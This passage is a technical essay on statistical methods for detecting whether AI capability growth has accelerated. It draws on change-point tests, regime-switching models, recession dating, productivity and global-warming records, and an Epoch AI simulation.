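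To detect a change that comes late, analysts usually use a moving window, comparing the old pace with the average of only the most recent gains so that noise from years ago drops out. Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000) proposed tests of this type, which in their simulations compared favourably with a test by Chu and colleagues when the change came late.

A window also limits how much evidence can build up. Suppose it covers seven record models, or about a year, and the training period covers twelve. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 0.95 points, so even a doubling would be only 2.1 standard errors. That would barely pass a one-time test, and a rule that repeats the test after every model needs a stricter threshold. A longer window would contain more evidence but would take longer to fill with faster gains. With twelve gains in the training period, the doubling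 would average at most 3.5 standard errors, however long the window.

All these procedures rely on a training period that is free of structural change, or at least assumed to be, as Knorre, Wagner and Grupe (2020) state in *Monitoring cointegrating polynomial regressions*. This assumption is demanding for AI progress. The pace of ECI gains changed in 2024, which leaves few gains at the current pace, and an AI-driven acceleration may begin so gradually that it is already part of the training data. If four of the twelve training gains were made at the faster pace, the estimated old pace would be 2.7 points instead of 2. The apparent increase to 4 would shrink by a third, and the information from each new model would fall by more than half.

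### Tests for explosive growth

The methods above test for a change from one steady pace to another, but the feedback loop between AI systems and AI research might produce a pace that keeps rising. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) adapts Page's rule to this case, using the example of a signal that grows stronger as an object comes closer. For each candidate onset date, the analyst calculates how large each later observation should be, given the time since that date, and then picks the candidate that fits best. If the mean gain in the running example rose by half a point with each record model, the evidence would reach 4.3 after about seven models, but the first three would contribute only a tenth of it.

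Another approach tests for instability without assuming a particular growth path. *Sequential monitoring for changes from stationarity to mild non-stationarity*, by Horváth, Liu and colleagues, extends the monitoring method of Chu and colleagues to a series that fluctuates around a fixed level and then begins to leave it. In the running example, the gains fluctuate around 2 points before the onset.

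The best-known tests for explosive growth come from research on financial bubbles. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles*, call a series explosive when its increases grow in proportion to its level. In its simplest form, the test fits the regression

y_t − y_{t−1} = a + b · y_{t−1} + error

and asks whether b is greater than zero, meaning that higher levels go together with larger increases. The analyst runs the regression on many windows that all end at the latest observation but start at different dates, and takes the largest test statistic. This way, an old quiet period doesn't hide a recent change. An episode begins when the statistic exceeds its critical value and ends when it falls below again. The three economists applied the method to the ratio of prices to dividends in the S&P 500 since 1871 and found well-known episodes such as the dot-com bubble.

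Two difficulties arise with AI capability scores. The published critical values assume a series with almost no steady trend, but the ECI rises steadily, so the analyst would have to simulate new ones. Also, b can be positive without a feedback loop. In the running example, the pace doubles once and then stays constant, yet b is positive in any window that spans the onset because gains are small at low scores and large at high scores.

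For a series of T observations, Phillips, Shi and Yu recommend that each window cover at least a fraction 0.01 + 1.8/√T of the series. With 20 record scores, that is about eight scores, or more than a year of record models.

They also require an episode to last for a minimum number of observations, proportional to ln T, before it counts. Because the analyst repeats the test at every date, the statistic will sometimes exceed its critical value by chance. The minimum duration screens out the many chance crossings that are brief. With 20 record scores and a proportionality factor of one, an episode must last about three record models, so the observer would wait another 21 weeks after the statistic crossed its critical value before the episode counted.

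## Regime-switching models: the probability that growth has changed state

Page's rule gives only an alarm or no alarm. A government deciding how much to prepare might prefer to know the probability that the pace of growth has changed, which regime-switching models estimate. The standard version comes from the economist James Hamilton, who assumed in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (1989) that the US economy jumps between a state in which it grows and a state in which it shrinks. Economists can't observe the state directly, so they infer it from growth figures, which are noisy in both states.

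The jumps follow a Markov chain, so the chance of being in a given state next period depends only on the current state. In the running example, suppose AI progress begins in the slow state, where each record model gains 2 points on average. Each new record model brings a 2% chance of a permanent switch to the fast state, where the average gain is 4 points. Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, thinks allowing a return is usually more natural, since recessions end and governments reverse their policies. A speed-up in AI could fade too, for instance if computing power ran short, but a permanent switch keeps the arithmetic simple and matches the definition of an acceleration as a lasting change.

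### One step of the filter

Hamilton's filter tracks the probability that growth is currently in the fast state and updates it with every observation. Suppose the probability is 38.1% after five models, and the sixth gains exactly 4 points.

1. Before looking at the new gain, the analyst allows for a switch since the last model. The probability rises to 38.1% + 2% · 61.9% = 39.3%.
2. The analyst works out how well each state explains the gain. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the density at 4 points is 0.199 in the fast state and 0.121 in the slow state. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 0.393 · 0.199 = 0.0784 for fast and 0.607 · 0.121 = 0.0734 for slow.
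3. The new probability is the fast share of the total: 0.0784 / (0.0784 + 0.0734) = 51.7%.

If the filter starts at zero and every gain after the onset is exactly 4 points, the probability is 3% after the first model, 16% after the third and 52% after the sixth, about ten months in. It reaches 89.9% after the tenth model and 94% after the eleventh, a year and a half in. Starting at zero slightly overstates the delay, because a long run of ordinary 2-point gains would leave the probability at about 3%, and from there it would pass 50% and 90% one model earlier.

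The estimated probability that growth has changed state depends a good deal on the assumed chance of a switch, and the data provide little evidence about that chance. Hamilton notes that most series contain few switches, which makes the parameters that govern switching difficult to estimate. The ECI contains one known change of pace, in 2024.

| Assumed chance of a switch per model | Average time until a switch | Probability passes 50% | Probability passes 90% |
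|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27 years | 9th model, 14 months | 14th model, 23 months |
| 2% | 6.7 years | 6th model, 10 months | 11th model, 18 months |
| 5% | 2.7 years | 5th model, 8 months | 8th model, 13 months |

Two observers with the same data can reach 90% nearly a year apart because they began with different expectations. But the filter does estimate what a government is likely to want to know, the probability that growth has changed state. If switches occur at the assumed rate, at least nine in ten signals at the 90% mark will be correct.

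Confirmation requires a known false alarm rate, so a probability of 90% is not enough by itself. The analyst can calculate that rate. If the pace never changed, a rule that signals at 50% would raise a false alarm roughly once in twelve years, and a rule that signals at 90% roughly once a century. These figures are close to those of Page's rule for similar delays, because the odds on the fast state, divided by 0.02, nearly equal the Shiryaev–Roberts sum of likelihood ratios over all starting dates. The filter uses the same evidence and adds an assumption about how often changes happen.

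That assumption also limits how much the filter reacts to a single surprise. The 6.0-point gain from OpenAI's o1 would have raised the probability from zero to about 8%, and the three smaller gains that followed would have lowered it to under 3%.

### Filtered and smoothed probabilities

The filtered probability that growth was in a particular state at a given AI model uses only the data up to that model. The smoothed probability re-estimates this using data from later models as well. The review article *Markov Switching* (2020) names two main advantages of the method: these estimates of the state in every period, and separate estimates of how the series behaves in each state.

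The two can differ widely for the same date. The next table shows both for the invented series from the CUSUM example, in which the acceleration begins after the fourth model.

| Record model | Gain (points) | Filtered probability of the fast state | Smoothed probability, after model 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3% | 6% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2% | 11% |
| 3 | 4.0 | 6% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2% | 30% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 9% | 56% |
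| 6 | 2.5 | 8% | 67% |
| 7 | 6.0 | 34% | 82% |
| 8 | 3.5 | 41% | 85% |
| 9 | 5.0 | 67% | 87% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 55% | 88% |
| 11 | 4.5 | 73% | 90% |
| 12 | 3.5 | 78% | 90% |
| 13 | 5.0 | 91% | 91% |

The smoothed probability first exceeds one half at model 5, where the faster gains begin, but an observer at that time would have seen a filtered probability of 9%. The filtered probability passes 90% only at model 13, where the CUSUM total also crossed its threshold. The two columns always agree for the latest model because no later data exist.

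Published charts can therefore make a method look much quicker than it would have been in use. Even a chart of filtered probabilities can do this if the analyst estimated the growth rates of the two states from the whole series, or used figures that statistical agencies have since revised. Economists learned this from recessions, which they have tracked publicly with regime-switching models for years.

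### Recessions: the record in real time

In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides after the fact when each recession began and ended. The models' results can be compared with its dates. *Calling Recessions in Real Time* (Hamilton, 2010) reports that gross domestic product (GDP) shrank at an average annual rate of 1.2% in the 45 quarters between 1947 and 2004 that the committee assigned to recessions, and grew at an average of 4.5% in the others. The standard deviation was a little over 3 points in both groups, so one quarter's growth is weak evidence of whether the economy is in recession. GDP grew in 19 of the 45 recession quarters, according to Econbrowser, the blog on which Hamilton publishes his recession index.

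The previous quarter's growth helps identify the current state, because recessions and expansions tend to last. By Hamilton's figures, a quarter with 1% growth has a 21% chance of belonging to a recession, barely more than the 20% for a quarter picked at random. If growth in the previous quarter was 6%, the chance falls to 11%.

Marcelle Chauvet and Hamilton tested the method on GDP figures as the government first reported them, and its reliability dropped considerably. They recommended waiting one more quarter for revisions and the next growth figure, and declaring a recession only when the probability exceeded 65%. Hamilton has published the resulting index every quarter since July 2005. The index stood at 46.9% in October 2008, after the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. It reached 88.4% in January 2009, when the government reported a sharp fall in GDP for the last quarter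 of 2008, and it then dated the start of the recession to the last quarter of 2007. This confirmation came about 13 months into a recession that lasted 18 months.

Other economists tracked the same recession with different data.

| Signal | Who and what data | Months after the peak of December 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2008 | Chauvet, four monthly indicators including payroll employment | 4 |
| April 2008 | Hamilton and Michael Owyang, employment growth in 48 states | 4 |
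| September 2008 | Hamilton, unemployment rate | 9 |
| December 2008 | NBER committee | 12 |
| January 2009 | Chauvet and Piger's rule, four monthly indicators | 13 |
| January 2009 | Hamilton's index, GDP only | 13 |

Hamilton would not rely on his own two faster models in another recession. The one based on state employment put the probability of a national recession near 100% because it treated data from 48 states as nearly independent evidence, although many of the same factors move employment in different states. The other uses the unemployment rate, which behaves differently from one decade to another. Counting every AI benchmark as separate evidence would repeat the state model's mistake, since one strong new AI model raises scores on many benchmarks at once.

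The latest filtered probability of recession can swing sharply from one month to the next, as it did before Chauvet and Piger's rule signalled a recession in January 2009. *A comparison of the real-time performance of business cycle dating methods* (Chauvet and Piger, 2005) tests how a regime-switching model would have performed at the time, using monthly data on employment, industrial production, sales and income as they stood before revision. Chauvet and Piger later adopted a strict rule of announcing a recession once the probability has been above 80% for three months in a row. Hamilton lists the probabilities Jeremy Piger published in late 2008, which first exceeded 50% in the report of 1 November. The probability was 99.2% with the September data but 16.1% with the October data, because industrial production and income had grown that month. The smoothed values for the three preceding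 months stayed above 80%, so the rule signalled a recession on 1 January 2009. Later data confirmed that the downturn had continued throughout.

The NBER committee has no fixed timetable and waits until it has no doubt left. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* gives the committee's record for the six recessions since 1980. It took 4 to 12 months to announce that a recession had begun, about 7 on average, and 8 to 21 months to announce that one had ended, about 15 on average. The committee was therefore slower to recognise growth picking up than growth falling away. It announced the start of the 1990 recession in April 1991, one month after the recession had ended, and the start of the 2020 recession in June of that year, two months after its end. It announced the start of the 2001 recession that November, in the recession's last month.

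The shortest of these delays, four months in 2020, followed an exceptionally large fall. As in Wald's test, a larger change carries more information per observation. By that measure, recessions are also easier to detect than the change in the running example. The gap of 5.7 points between the two average growth rates is about 1.7 standard deviations, which gives 1.4 units of information per quarter, compared with 0.5 per record model. Record models appear almost twice as often as GDP figures, so recession data supply evidence only about one and a half times as fast.

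Attempts to forecast recessions did worse than attempts to recognise them. James Stock and Mark Watson began publishing monthly recession probabilities in 1988, from a model that fitted past recessions very well. According to Hamilton, its forecasts three and six months ahead never reached 50% during the recession of 1990–91, partly because an interest rate gap that had widened before every earlier recession in their sample hardly changed. Their measure of current conditions signalled a recession by November 1990, four months after the peak.

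### The productivity speed-up of the 1990s

The rise in US productivity growth in the mid-1990s is a closer parallel to an AI-driven acceleration than a recession is. Recessions are sharp and short, but this was a lasting change in a growth rate, and many economists doubted it while it was happening. Productivity, measured as output per hour of work outside farming, grew by close to 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, by about 1.5% until 1995, and then by about 3% again.

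Productivity growth varies so much from quarter to quarter that the change was hard to see. *Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich 2003) gives the standard deviation of quarterly growth as 3.9 points at an annual rate. A regime-switching model later estimated the two underlying growth rates at 1.3% and 2.9%. At these values, each quarter provides about 0.08 units of information, a sixth of what a record model provides in the running example. An observer who knew the exact starting date and used only the productivity figures would need about 36 quarters, or nine years, to reach the 5% standard of Wald's one-sided test.

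James Kahn and Robert Rich, economists then writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, therefore looked for other series with the same trend as productivity. In standard growth theory, output per hour, pay per hour, and consumption per hour worked all grow at the same long-run rate, so a lasting rise in productivity growth should appear in all three. They fitted a model in which this common trend switches between a high-growth and a low-growth state, with a second component for the business cycle. The productivity figures alone, even corrected for the business cycle, did not establish that the trend had switched. The three series together showed that a switch was fairly likely, but only once the data ran through the end of 1999.

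Kahn and Rich checked the timing in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), using the data available each August. With the 1997 data, the long-run forecast did not really change. With the 1998 data, the probability of high growth rose distinctly, and the 1999 estimates were almost the same as those made with hindsight. The model places the switch in 1997, so they conclude that it would have detected the change within two years. The delay is closer to three years if counted from 1996, when average growth picked up.

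Even this record is better than an economist could have had in 1999, because Kahn and Rich ran the model afterwards, knowing what they hoped to find. Hamilton calls such tests simulated real-time analysis, and distinguishes them from publishing each probability before the outcome is known. Economists writing at the time disagreed about the acceleration. Kahn and Rich cite Robert Gordon, who in 2000 attributed about half of it to the business cycle and much of the rest to the technology sector alone. Others, such as Kevin Stiroh in 2002, found that the gains had spread to industries that invested heavily in information technology.

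Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, instead tested a whole series for a break at an unknown date and then estimated the date. He applied these methods to productivity in durable goods manufacturing, a monthly series that runs from March 1947 to April 2001 according to Quantargo's *US Labor Productivity*. His article appeared about five years after the pickup began. Such tests can date a break in the record, but they do not estimate how long the new pace will last. Kahn and Rich count the ability to do so as an advantage of their own model.

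Data revisions also affected the model. From the middle of 2005, weak figures for pay growth led it to assign a noticeably higher probability to a return to low growth, and this warning lasted about a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then revised pay growth upwards, and the estimates returned to the high-growth state. Kahn and Rich's remedy is to add related series, but they acknowledge that an inaccurate price index would distort several of them at once. The ECI and the time horizon have the same weakness, because they measure the same AI models and partly reflect the same changes in training.

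Missing a real change in growth can also do harm. When productivity growth slowed around 1973, the slowdown went unrecognised for years. In the usual account, which Kahn and Rich repeat, policymakers overestimated how much the economy could produce and kept interest rates too low, which contributed to double-digit inflation.

### A state that has never occurred

In both records, the state to be detected had occurred before. Hamilton's estimates for recessions come from 45 earlier quarters of recession, and the high-growth state of the late 1990s resembled the 25 years before 1973. An AI-driven acceleration would have no such precedent. Hamilton's method estimates each state's growth rate from the periods spent in that state, so it cannot estimate the growth rate of a state that has never occurred. The fast pace of 4 points in the running example is therefore an assumption.

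This also undermines the obvious test for a second state, which is to fit the model with one state and with two and compare the fits. If there has only ever been one state, the data contain no information about the second state's growth rate or the chance of leaving it. Hamilton explains that the usual thresholds for comparing the fits then no longer apply, and econometricians need special methods to interpret the result.

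A model fitted to past data may also put the new pace in the wrong state. Epoch AI's two-slope fit to the ECI rises 8.3 points a year before the spring of 2024 and 15.5 points a year after it. A two-state model fitted to the same scores would probably estimate similar paces. It would put the probability of the faster state near 100% today, and would still do so if progress roughly doubled to 30 points a year, so the analyst would see no sign of the change.

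Assuming a value for the fast pace brings a different risk. If it is set at 4 points and every gain is exactly 3, each gain fits both states equally well. The probability of the fast state still rises, because the assumed 2% chance of a switch accumulates from model to model. It passes 50% at the 35th model, nearly five years later, even though the data favor neither state. If the gains are 6 points, the probability passes 90% at the fourth model, but the filter's fast pace remains 4.

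One way to handle uncertainty about the new pace is to express it as a prior distribution and let the data narrow it. Hamilton describes how Bayesian statisticians do this. A computer alternates many thousands of times between drawing a plausible history of states given the growth rates and drawing plausible growth rates given that history. In histories where the fast state has not yet occurred, its growth rate is drawn from the prior alone. As faster gains arrive, they begin to determine that rate.

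The change of 2024 offers one starting point for such a prior. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the speed-up factor runs from 1.3 to 3.1, which would turn an average gain of 2 points into one between 2.6 and 6.2. Suppose the analyst gives equal weight to new paces of 3, 4 and 6 points and keeps the 2% chance of a switch. If the gains turn out to be 4 points, the probability of some faster state passes 50% at the eighth model instead of the sixth, and 90% at the twelfth instead of the eleventh. If they are 3 points, it passes 50% at the 20th model instead of the 35th. Allowing for several new paces therefore delays the 90% mark by only a month or two when the speed-up is a doubling, and it shortens the wait by years when the speed-up is smaller. The prior still rests on a single earlier change, which had other causes and may be a poor guide to the size of an AI-driven one.

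Another reply is to allow more than two states. Most applications use two or three, because each additional state needs its own data, but Hamilton sees considerable promise in models with many states defined by a few parameters or by prior information. For AI progress, an analyst could assume that each state has twice the pace of the one before, with average gains of 2, 4, 8 and 16 points. One assumption then covers all the states, and a pace that kept rising would move through them in order.

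Statisticians have also developed models with an open-ended number of states. After every observation, such a model assigns some probability to a state that has never occurred and draws that state's growth rate from a prior distribution. The analyst no longer has to fix the number of states in advance, but still has to specify how far a new growth rate is likely to be from the old ones and how often new states appear. Both could be estimated from a long series with many changes, such as a century of business cycles. The ECI has changed pace only once since 2021, so the analyst has to set them almost entirely by judgement.

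## How much data a steeper trend needs

The waits calculated so far for the running example depend on the assumption that the noise in one gain is independent of the noise in the next. If a record model gains 3 points more than usual, every later score is also 3 points higher than it would have been. Statisticians call such a series a random walk with drift. Its scores wander away from any straight line and have no tendency to return to it.

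Noise can also be measurement error around a trend line. If the benchmarks happen to overstate one model's ability by 3 points, that error doesn't carry over to the next model's score. The two kinds of noise look much the same on a chart of a few gains, but the time needed to confirm a doubling of the pace differs between them by a factor of three or four.

### Evidence that grows with the cube of time

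For a fair comparison of the two cases, the gains should have the same spread. In the running example, a gain has a variance of 4. If the noise is measurement error, each gain contains the errors of both the new model and its predecessor, so its variance is twice that of a level. A level variance of 2, or a standard deviation of 1.4 points, therefore gives the same spread.

Suppose the pace doubles from 2 to 4 points per record model. If shocks stay in the level, only the size of each new gain is informative, and each gain adds 0.5 units of evidence on average. If the noise is measurement error instead, the analyst can compare each score with the extended old trend line. The first three models after the onset lie on average 2, 4 and 6 points above that line, while the noise stays at 1.4 points. The evidence from each score is the square of this average distance divided by twice the noise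 variance, which gives 1, 4 and 9 units.

| Record models after the onset | Total evidence if shocks stay | Total evidence if errors fade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 14 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 30 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 285 |

Limiting false alarms to one in ten years requires 4.3 units of evidence, the threshold in Lorden's bound. Reaching it takes nine models in the first case and two in the second.

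The general formula follows from the same sum. Suppose the slope rises by b points a year, r scores arrive per year, and each has an error variance of σ². After t years the true level lies b·t above the old line, so a score at that moment adds b²t²/(2σ²) units. Adding up all the scores until time T gives approximately

evidence = r · b² · T³ / (6σ²)

Setting this equal to ln γ, where γ is the average number of observations between false alarms, and solving for T gives the detection delay:

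T = ∛( 6σ² · ln γ / (r · b²) )

In the running example σ² is 2, ln γ is 4.3, r is 7.4 and b is 14.9 points a year. The fraction is 0.0315 and its cube root is 0.316 years, or about four months, compared with 14 months if every shock stays. (The formula treats scores as a continuous stream. Counted model by model, the second record arrives after a little over three months.)

The method behind this calculation is general. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) covers signals that keep moving further from their old distribution after a change, as infections do early in a pandemic. The expected evidence then follows a growth function instead of a straight line, and the delay is the time that function takes to reach ln γ. The classical rules require evidence to accumulate faster than the logarithm of the number of observations, which a cubic function easily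 does.

The cube root also makes the wait much less sensitive to everything else.

| Change to the running example | Delay if shocks stay | Delay if errors fade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 months | 4 months |
| Pace rises by half instead of doubling | 4.6 years | 6 months |
| One false alarm per century instead of per decade | 21 months | 4.4 months |
| Standard deviation of the noise halved | 3.5 months | 2.4 months |

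More frequent scores help only if the noise is measurement error. In that case, eight times as many scores on the same line would halve the wait. If shocks to the level persist, they accumulate over the year whether or not anyone measures in between, so extra measurements add no information about the drift. An analyst who wants to use every release, not just the records, is therefore assuming that the noise is measurement error.

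### When the old slope is unknown

An observer who knows the old trend line exactly has to wait four months. A line fitted to past scores has an error in its slope. When the analyst extends that line into the future, the error produces a gap that grows over time, just as a real acceleration would.

Suppose the analyst has scores covering a years before the onset and estimates the old line and the new slope together. The evidence after n years then shrinks by the factor (a/(a+n))³. If T is the delay with a known line, the delay becomes

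T / (1 − T/a)

With twelve earlier gains, or 1.6 years of records, the wait in the running example rises from 3.8 months to 4.7. With five earlier gains, it would be about seven months. If the earlier record is no longer than T, the test on average never reaches its threshold, however much data arrives after the onset, because the earlier data do not determine the old slope precisely enough.

The same correction applies when shocks stay in the level, and there it lengthens the delay far more. With twelve earlier gains, a delay of 8.6 models grows to 8.6/(1 − 8.6/12), or about 30 models, which takes about four years. Page's rule needed only nine models because its cautious threshold left some slack, which is not available to a test whose guarantee must hold whatever the old pace was.

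### Weatherhead's formula

Environmental scientists ask a closely related question when they set up a monitoring station: how many years of measurements will it take to see a trend of a given size? Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, answered it for monthly data such as ozone and ultraviolet radiation:

n* = [ (3.3 · σ_N / |ω₀|) · √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)) ]^(2/3)

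Here n* is the number of years, σ_N the standard deviation of the monthly noise, ω₀ the trend per year, and φ the correlation between the noise in one month and the next. An estimated trend counts as real if it exceeds two standard errors, and the 3.3 appears because the true trend has to be about 3.3 standard errors for a 90% chance of that. The exponent is 2/3 because the standard error is inversely proportional to the length of the record to the power 3/2. Raising the bracket to the power 2/3 is the same as squaring it and taking the cube root, so this is the cube-root law again.

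Weatherhead and colleagues give the example of a trend of 5% per decade in data with monthly noise of 10%. The trend takes 16.3 years to detect if the noise is uncorrelated, 23.4 years at a correlation of 0.5, and 33.3 years at 0.8. An analyst who ignored a correlation of 0.5 would expect an answer about seven years too early. As the correlation approaches 1, the detection time goes to infinity. At a correlation of 1, the noise no longer fades and the series is a random walk.

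The correlation φ is itself hard to estimate. For an ozone record from Tateno in Japan, the formula gives about 14 years. If φ were estimated from only two years of data, the 95% interval around that figure would be 9 to 20 years. With five years of data, it would narrow to 11 to 17.

The formula applies to the running example if the change in slope is treated as the trend to be detected. It assumes twelve observations a year and the example has 7.4, so σ_N has to be multiplied by 1.27. The result is about six and a half months, which is a rough figure because only four scores arrive in that time. It is longer than the four months from the cube-root formula because it is the time needed for a 90% chance of detection, not an average delay, and because the calculation doesn't use the fact that the new line starts where the old one ended.

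A trend also takes longer to confirm when the data shift suddenly in level. A new instrument or a volcanic eruption can move all later measurements up or down, and the analyst then has to estimate the size of the step along with the trend. Weatherhead and colleagues found that this can add 50% or more to the wait. Capability scores have steps too. o1 produced one in the ECI, and a change in the set of benchmarks can produce another.

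### The dispute over a surge in global warming

Global temperature is a useful example of how hard an acceleration can be to confirm. The record is long, public and well understood, and its noise mostly fades, so a hot year caused by El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, doesn't permanently raise later temperatures. Even so, climate scientists have argued for several years about whether warming sped up after about 2013.

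Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, searched four temperature records up to 2023 for changes in slope. Their continuous trend model found one change around 1970 in each record and none afterwards. In HadCRUT, a British record, the best candidate for a recent change was 2012, after which the fitted slope rose 53%, from 0.019 to 0.029 °C a year. The difference was 1.5 standard errors. The threshold for detecting a change would have been 2.0 if theory or other data had fixed the year 2012 in advance, but it was 3.1 because the researchers chose the year by searching through all of them. To cross that threshold by 2023, the new slope would have had to be 0.039 °C a year, about twice the old one.

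The cube-root formula reproduces this. A threshold of 3.1 standard errors corresponds to 4.8 units of evidence, and the annual noise in HadCRUT is 0.097 °C. With 43 years of earlier data, the formula gives 11 years to detect a doubling that began in 2012, or 2023. For the 53% increase it gives 21 years, or 2033, and somewhat longer allowing for the slight correlation between years. Using simulations, Beaulieu and colleagues similarly found that a change of about 35% that began around 2010 would become detectable around 2035.

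Warming takes much longer to confirm than the running example because the change is smaller relative to the noise. Each year after 2012 moved the trend only another 0.01 °C from the old line, a tenth of one year's noise. In the running example, each record moves it by 1.4 times the noise.

The result also depends on the noise model. When Beaulieu and colleagues assumed that the errors in successive years were independent, the same kind of search found several changes after 1970, including an acceleration in 2012. But the errors left over were strongly correlated, so the assumption was false and the changes were spurious. They thought the record was too short to tell whether the pace of warming had changed, and noted that removing known influences such as El Niño would allow earlier detection.

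In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (March 2026), Foster and Rahmstorf estimated the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and variations in solar output from independent measurements and subtracted them from five temperature records. In the unadjusted data, extended to 2024, the acceleration still missed the 95% level. In the adjusted data, the same kind of search as in the 2024 study found a change in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence in all five records. A second test, which fitted a steadily curving trend, gave over 98% confidence. Without the very hot years 2023 and 2024, the search still reached 95% in two of the records. According to Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says*, Foster said climate scientists had agreed the rate was higher but had been unable to prove it statistically.

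The adjustment supplied the missing precision, and it has drawn most of the criticism. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but points out that the tests treat the adjusted data as exact, although the subtraction is itself an estimate and leaves some natural variability in the series. In climate models, the average warming rate rises from 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 °C per decade in 2013–2025, but the ranges for the two periods overlap. Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge that they may not have removed all of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024.

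In the preprint *Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series*, Triacca and Pasini (2026) objected to the treatment of correlated noise. They found leftover correlation and a seasonal pattern in the adjusted data, modelled both, and ran a different test for a break at an unknown date. The break dates hardly changed, and all five breaks were significant at the 1% level. In the unadjusted data, only one record had a significant break at the 5% level. The objection was reasonable, but these results depended far more on the adjustment than on the treatment of noise.

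*Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) examines when a test could first have detected the acceleration in warming as the data came in. It starts with data from 1970 to 1990, adds one month at a time up to the end of 2025, and tests each of the 432 resulting windows for upward curvature, controlling for El Niño and solar activity. An ordinary 5% test first signalled in March 2016 for NASA's record, in May 2017 for the record of the US agency NOAA, and in December 2017 for ERA5, a European record. After correction for repeated testing, the first signals came in September 2023, July 2023 and July 2024, respectively. HadCRUT and the Berkeley Earth record never gave one.

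If the change began in 2013 or 2014, the corrected test took about ten years to find it in the three records where it succeeded. The uncorrected test found it six to seven and a half years sooner, but its false alarm rate was unknown. Without the controls, the corrected test found no change in any record.

Vera-Valdés also proves that a test for a break will eventually report one in a trend that curves upward smoothly. In that case, the reported date doesn't correspond to any event. An AI-driven acceleration would probably be gradual too, so the date of even a confirmed break in capability scores might be misleading about when the acceleration began.

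Researchers still disagree about the acceleration of global warming. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) attributes part of the spread in estimates to the trend shapes analysts allow and the periods they cover. In Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*, Robert Lund, one of the statisticians behind the 2024 study, was still unsure that warming had accelerated. *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming* (2026) fitted a model to progressively longer records for each region and found that acceleration became detectable earlier in some regions, especially at high latitudes, than in the global average. Similarly, a combined index of AI capabilities could hide an early speed-up in one field, such as programming. Anyone tracking many fields separately would again need to correct for the number of tests.

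### Epoch AI's simulation

Ho and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure the delay for AI in December 2025, when they tested their monitoring rule on simulated data. Each model's capability follows a line whose slope doubles at a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, plus independent, normally distributed noise. Benchmark difficulty rises along a separate straight line. In their example settings, 600 models appear over ten years, and each takes a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The simulation keeps only scores within certain bounds, such as 5% to 95%.

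The rule estimates capabilities from these benchmark scores alone, then compares the frontier models' slopes before and after the estimated bend. In the main example, it detected the doubling about three months after the onset.

Ho and colleagues then varied the conditions:

| Condition | Range | Effect on the detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.5 to 4 times the baseline | 4.1 times as long at the highest noise as at the lowest, on average |
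| Share of models that accelerate | 25% or 100% | 27% shorter when all models accelerate |
| Size of the acceleration | 2, 4 or 8 times the old pace | Small |

The noise result agrees closely with the cube-root law. Eight times the standard deviation should lengthen the wait by a factor of 8^(2/3), or 4. If the shocks permanently shifted the level, the factor would be 64. The effect of the share of models also roughly matches the formula. If only a quarter of the scores carry the signal, the wait should be 1.6 times as long, and in the simulation it was about 1.4 times as long.

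The third result doesn't fit the formula, by which a quadrupling of the pace should take about half as long to detect as a doubling, because it adds three times as much slope. The weak effect also surprised Ho and colleagues. One possible explanation is that a wait of two or three months is already close to the minimum, because the rule can't estimate a slope until a few frontier models have come out after the bend.

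The speed came with many false alarms. The rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Lowering the average from 38% to 5% triples the evidence required but, if the cube-root law holds, lengthens the wait by a factor of only about 1.5, to three or four months.

The simulation's noise also seems realistic. Its standard deviation is 0.05 on the scale that Ho and colleagues use, or about 1.2 ECI points, slightly less than the 1.4 assumed above for the running example. The benchmark coverage is realistic too, since each simulated model takes seven or eight benchmarks before filtering and the real data set averages 7.4 scores per model.

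Other assumptions make detection easier than it would be in practice. The simulated models have scores as soon as they appear, and the pace changes on a single day. Most importantly, the noise is independent from model to model, so no simulated model raises the scores of all its successors, as o1 did. To justify using a normal distribution for the noise, Ho and colleagues checked how real models deviate from the trend. One test found no conflict with a normal distribution, but three others rejected it. None of the four addresses whether the deviations persist from one model to the next, which mostly determines how long confirmation takes.

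### Which kind of noise capability scores contain

Both kinds are probably present. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 2 points. If errors of that size were independent, gains between record models would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, well above the observed 1.5. Neighbouring models must therefore share part of the error, perhaps because they are tested on the same benchmarks, and that part cancels out when one score is subtracted from the next. The rest could still account for most of the scatter in the gains.

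Genuine advances, on the other hand, persist. The jump that came with the first reasoning models lasted because later models used the same technique. Choosing only record models also makes errors last longer. If a model's score is 3 points too high, later models count as records only if they beat the inflated score, so the error stays in the series until one does.

When lasting shocks cause only part of the variance, the delay falls between the two extremes. In the next table, the standard deviation of a gain stays at 2 points and the threshold at 4.3, while the share of the variance from lasting shocks varies. The table assumes that the analyst knows this share and the old pace.

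| Share of the variance from lasting shocks | Record models needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 3 months |
| 10% | 3 | 5 months |
| 25% | 4 | 6 months |
| 50% | 5 | 8 months |
| 100% | 9 | 14 months |

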